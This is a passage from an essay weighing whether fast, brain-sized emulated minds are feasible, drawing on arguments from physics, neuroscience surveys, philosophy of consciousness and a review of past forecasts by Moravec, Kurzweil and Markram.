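*Think Twice* also challenges the assumption that the waiting time is fixed, arguing that a superhuman AI could run experiments faster, design them more efficiently, run many at once and choose more informative ones. Its main historical example is the Second World War, and it estimates that innovation then ran three or four times faster than before. That supports the claim that more money and effort can speed up research, but the increase is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

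How much these methods help depends on which experiments need the results of earlier ones. A thousand week-long experiments take 19 years if a laboratory does them one after another. If none depends on another and there is enough equipment, they can all be done in one week. If they have to be done in ten rounds, each based on the last, they take ten weeks. A fast mind would plan each round in minutes and might find a way to use fewer rounds, but it can't shorten the longest necessary experiment. To show that a drug protects people for ten years, researchers have to follow them for ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

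A later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, is more optimistic about fast progress. It finds that limits to prediction are real but do little to restrict what AI could achieve, and it describes AI becoming a major or dominant actor within days or weeks as plausible. Part of its case is that nobody has established a meaningful minimum time for such a transition, which is a good reason not to rule out a fast one but isn't evidence that it would happen.

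Speed should help most in work that needs little from the outside world. Spigler suggests mathematics, computer science and philosophy, and Hanson imagines a very fast em spending its whole subjective life on one large piece of software. Even in such work, computers would seem slower to a fast upload and therefore less useful, as Hanson noted in 1994. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would wait six subjective weeks for a program that takes an hour. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a one-gigahertz processor would seem to complete only a thousand cycles per second. A fast mind could use many processors at once, but only for calculations that it could divide among them.

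## Science fiction or permitted extrapolation: arguments, surveys and past forecasts

Hanson, Bostrom and Spigler take fast minds for granted and ask what would follow. But brain emulation sounds like science fiction to most people, according to State of Brain Emulation (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed *The Age of Em* for Econlib, calls the arrival of ems "astronomically unlikely". Defenders reply that a small, fast mind only extends what physics already allows.

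### What physical law permits

The defence starts from the fact that the brain is a physical object, and nobody has found anything in it that breaks the known laws of physics. A computer with enough time and memory can approximate those laws closely. Electronic circuits also work much faster than neurons. An H100's clock ticks more than a million times during a single neuron's spike. So a computer could in principle do what a brain does, but faster.

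The physicist David Deutsch argues more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if something were impossible no matter what people knew, that regularity would itself be a law of nature, so the thing would be forbidden.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who calls a fast mind impossible, because they have to name the physical law that forbids it. Defenders often want it to establish more, but showing that physics permits each of two things doesn't show that it permits both at once. No physical law forbids a brain-sized machine, or one that runs a million times faster than a brain. But a machine that was both, at the brain's energy per operation, would have to shed 20 megawatts of heat from 1.3 litres, about four times the best cooling anyone has measured for that volume.

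Deutsch's argument also leaves out time and money. The right knowledge might take a decade to find or ten thousand years, and somebody has to want the result enough to pay for it. In the late 1950s, American engineers began designing Project Orion, a spaceship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. They flew a small model using chemical explosives, and nobody found a physical reason why the full-sized ship couldn't fly. Then a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space, the funding ended, and nobody has ever built one. Even a machine that would work once finished may need parts that nobody can make, which is what Smalley and Drexler argued about.

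### How much detail a copy needs

Neuroscientists who doubt emulation usually doubt that anyone can identify, measure and compute everything that matters, and rarely dispute the physics. McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine* collects the views of six researchers at MIT. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with present knowledge, though he adds "never say never". Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says that researchers don't have a list of all the circuits in the human brain. Researchers also disagree about whether recordings of activity would suffice or an emulation must be biophysically accurate. Since a wiring diagram has not been enough to emulate the worm, Davy Deng wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

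These doubts leave open whether the list of necessary details ever ends. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung addresses this question in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from one of his books. Every neuron has its own arrangement of ion channels, so in principle every neuron behaves differently. If neurons varied without limit, researchers could learn nothing about one neuron by measuring another.

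Seung answers that neurons come in types. Neurons of one type generally behave alike, so researchers could model each type once and reuse the model. Detailed neuron models often have millions of parameters, according to Schons. At a million parameters of four bytes each, separate models for 86 billion neurons would take about 340 petabytes, or 170 times the 2 petabytes that a whole emulation might need. Models for 10,000 types would take only 40 gigabytes. Reusing models would not reduce the computation, however, because the machine would still have to run a model for every neuron.

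Seung himself describes one way the answer could fail. Transmitter molecules can leak out of a synapse and affect neurons that have no connection to it. If such leaks matter and no simple model captures them, researchers might have to simulate atoms, which he considers infeasible on any foreseeable computer.

Most of his colleagues don't expect to go that far. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how brains store long-term memories. About 70% agreed that memories lie mainly in the pattern of connections and the strengths of synapses rather than in molecular detail. A majority thought someone reading a memory from a brain could ignore the atomic features of its molecules, but a majority also thought the reader would need the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. The respondents reached no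 clear agreement about scales between individual molecules and structures half a micrometre across.

Researchers may have to measure molecules that a model doesn't have to simulate. For example, the receptors at a synapse may matter only because they set its strength, which a program can store in a few bytes. So the survey is some evidence that the necessary detail is finite, but not of how much detail a running model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as a strictly empirical question, and propose collecting every kind of data from worms, flies and zebrafish larvae to find out which details a faithful model needs.

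How much biological detail an emulation needs matters more for small minds than for emulation in general. If learning requires simulating protein chemistry, at a thousand times the computation of the detailed 2025 scenario, a government might still build the machine, but it would be a thousand times larger on the same hardware.

### Computability and consciousness

The mathematician Roger Penrose thinks that physics prevents an ordinary computer from matching a human mind. He bases his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) on Gödel's theorem. Any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, and Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that the statement is true. If so, no fixed set of rules, and therefore no program, captures what the mathematician does.

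Critics reply that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody could check the consistency of rules as complicated as those a brain follows. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so their reasoning may not be consistent.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that the uncomputable process consists of quantum events in microtubules. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states there would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, a ten-billionth as long as a spike, though Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. Few neuroscientists seem to share Penrose's view. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what might be needed, beyond a static snapshot of the brain, to read memories, only 5.2% of respondents chose quantum-level properties. If Penrose is right, a machine that used the same physics might still think, but none of the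 estimates of size and speed would apply to it.

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a program might behave exactly like a person, but argued that running it would not be enough to produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives perfect answers without understanding them. Searle extended the argument to brain emulation by having the man instead open and close valves in water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons.

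Whether Searle's comparison with rain works depends on what a mind produces. Simulated rain doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated calculator gives real sums. If the output that matters is a proof or a decision, a simulated brain can produce it. Searle may still be right about understanding, but his argument doesn't limit what the machine could do or how fast it could do it.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, former head of brain research at the Allen Institute, reaches a similar conclusion from integrated information theory. Under this theory, proposed by Giulio Tononi, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts physically constrain one another as a whole. In *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), Koch argues that an emulation on a conventional computer would have almost no experience, because consciousness depends on how the transistors affect each other, not on the program they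 run. He thinks hardware wired like a brain could be conscious. *Biostasis*, a roadmap for research on preserving people for possible revival, describes the same division among researchers. Some think matching the brain's computations would be enough, while others think a conscious emulation might require neuromorphic hardware.

If Koch is right, a conscious emulation might need a separate physical circuit for each neuron, which would change the size of the machine. It would then be more like Heidelberg's wafers, which would fill a large building at human scale.

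The theory is controversial. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that its formula rates some simple grids of logic gates as more conscious than a person, and Tononi accepted the result. Caitlin Lienkaemper, another researcher in the McGovern Institute article, thinks that a very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious but points out that scientists have no agreed way to measure consciousness.

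### Resemblance to fiction

The physicist Robert Forward's well-known novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980) features small, fast minds. Its creatures are the size of sesame seeds and live on the surface of a neutron star. Their bodies run on nuclear reactions instead of chemical ones, so they live about a million times faster than people. Within weeks, a human crew in orbit sees them go from savagery to a civilisation more advanced than the crew's.

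The likeness is close, but it is a reason for doubt only if unworkable ideas resemble fiction more often than workable ones do. If they did so twice as often, someone who gave small, fast minds a 20% chance should lower it to 11% on learning of Forward's novel. But novelists have written about Moon landings and video calls as well as time travel, and they choose ideas to suit the story. Nobody has fairly counted how often each kind of idea resembles fiction, so there is no good reason to think the two rates differ much. The fiction that came true doesn't support emulation either, because people who cite it pick the successes.

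Forward and Drexler also used the same method, comparing a fast physical process with a slow biological one, which is why both arrived at a speedup of a million. Forward could assume that nuclear matter forms stable bodies, but Drexler had to calculate how much water would cool his machine, and readers can check that calculation.

Caplan's objection is better because it depends on how extreme a claim is, not on who else has made it. He writes in Econlib that "almost all fantastic claims are false", in response to Hanson's forecast that the em economy would double every month. The principle applies to minds too, and it is a sound starting point. The objection gets stronger with each added condition, since a human-equivalent mind that is also a million times faster and fits in a cubic centimetre is less likely than one that is merely human-equivalent.

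The objection that a claim sounds like science fiction gets weaker once someone can check part of the claim. Electronic neurons that run a thousand times faster than living ones also sound fantastic, but chips in Heidelberg contain many of them. The science writer Carl Zimmer did this kind of checking for Scientific American. He was tempted to dismiss Kurzweil's predictions as half-baked science fiction, but he visited researchers working on the relevant technology. None of them took Kurzweil's vision seriously, yet even the cautious ones expected changes to the brain that Zimmer found unsettling.

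### What past forecasters got right

People have predicted brain-equivalent computers for fifty years, so some of the predicted dates have passed. The table compares six predictions with what happened. Its price comparisons use the 32-bit arithmetic speed and list price of consumer graphics cards, excluding the price of the rest of the computer.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1980s: 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2017, for about $700 |
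| Moravec, 1990s: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | About 2030 | Roughly met in 2025, allowing for inflation |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 | 2019 | Missed by a factor of more than 100 |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2020 | Missed by a factor of more than 100 |
| Kurzweil: a simulation of the entire human brain | 2025 | Enough neurons by 2024, but no working brain |
| Markram, 2009: a simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed |

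Moravec did best on hardware, but only after several revisions, which he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In 1974, he thought that doing a brain's work took 10¹² operations per second and that a project on the scale of Apollo could provide them in ten years, but there was no such project. He later raised the requirement to 10¹³, and then to 10¹⁴ when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (Moravec, 1998) predicts that cheap machines will have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. That has come true if 10¹⁴ is enough, but Carlsmith's central estimate is ten times higher.

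Moravec was much less successful at predicting what the hardware would do. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he expected general-purpose robots by 2010, with about as much computing power as a reptile's brain. They would clean houses, weed lawns and cook particular dishes after their owners loaded the right program. By 2010 an ordinary laptop had more than enough power for this, but nobody could buy such a robot.

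Kurzweil's hardware dates were too early. The sceptical blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares his 1999 forecast with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations per second, about 1/1,800 of the speed he expected from a cheaper machine. Graphics cards gave more speed per dollar but still fell far short of his forecast. In Scientific American's *Merging of mind and machine*, he wrote that computer speed per dollar was doubling every year. At that rate it would have risen more than 200-fold between March 2017 and January 2025, but on Nvidia's best gaming cards it roughly tripled. Speeds in low-precision formats rose much faster, but emulations can use those formats for only part of their work.

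If that slower trend continued, in a little under 70 years the arithmetic of 20,000 processors would cost what one processor's does now. Two graphics cards are little evidence for such a forecast, but it still shows how much the old predictions of cheap brain-sized computers depended on assuming yearly doubling.

Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient", according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected knowledge of the brain to keep up because the resolution of scanners and the size of brain databases were also doubling about once a year, or growing a thousandfold per decade. By the measure in *State of Brain Emulation*, the ability to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s.

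This may be the main reason the brain models are late. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain by 2029 and use what they learned to build an AI that could pass as human. The AI part has gone better than the neuroscience. OpenAI built its language model GPT-4.5 without reverse-engineering a brain, and in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took it for the human 73% of the time.

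Henry Markram's forecast failed most clearly. He started the Blue Brain project in Switzerland in 2005, and Scientific American reports that in a 2009 lecture he promised a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2015, his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The European Union had meanwhile set similar goals for its Human Brain Project, which had a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. State of Brain Emulation credits this work with useful tools and data but says several of the original goals proved harder than expected.

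When Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain in 2009, Markram called it a scam in a letter he copied to reporters. Seung thought the accusation cast doubt on the whole enterprise, including Blue Brain, because Markram had no clear test of success either. Without such a test, a forecaster can announce success as soon as the neuron count is large enough. For example, the Fudan simulation satisfies the wording of Kurzweil's forecast for 2025 but has almost none of the abilities he had in mind.

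A missed date is weak evidence about whether something is possible. But these misses suggest that forecasters should estimate progress in hardware and knowledge of the brain separately, since one may arrive without the other.

### What researchers expect now

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked respondents for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that "there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of at least one worm, mouse and human. The table shows the median answers.

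| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The question covered only whether and when an emulation would exist, so one that filled a data centre and ran slower than a person could still have counted if its behaviour matched the original's. The date for humans is also imprecise, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

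The sample has weaknesses too. The researchers wrote to specialists in memory storage, offering $75, and to people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference, offering $20. Only 12.1% of the first group and 7.3% of the second responded, and 230 people finished the questionnaire. One of the three authors works for a foundation devoted to biostasis. But the researchers mentioned only the neuroscience of memory in the invitation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for emulation chose to take part.

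Schons is more optimistic. He guesses that if a brain with under a million neurons is emulated first, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He doubts AI will shorten the schedule much, because the slow steps involve handling living or preserved tissue.

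Schons's date differs from the survey's partly because the two refer to different kinds of emulation. The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the particular brain it came from. Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, with data from many people and no particular person's memories.

Another part depends on whether researchers need to record every neuron. Today's best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times per second. Recording 86 billion neurons 200 times per second would take 860,000 times as much data per second. At fivefold growth per decade, reaching that rate would take 85 years, until about 2110. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent growth has been faster, about a hundredfold since 2008. If that continued, the date would be about 2075.

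Schons's date depends on researchers instead learning to infer how most neurons behave, an approach he calls speculative. Ila Fiete, who directs a computational neuroscience centre at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute article that early attempts to infer the function of individual neurons from wiring diagrams show some promise. But those attempts relied on existing knowledge of what the circuits do, which researchers lack for most of the brain.

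The Allen Institute's claim that scientists now see human emulation as a matter of "when, not if" goes further than the survey supports. Only about a tenth of respondents gave human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever happening. But the median respondent gave a 40% chance that anyone could, even in theory, make an accurate emulation from a well-preserved brain without recordings of its activity during life. With such recordings, the median rose to 62%.
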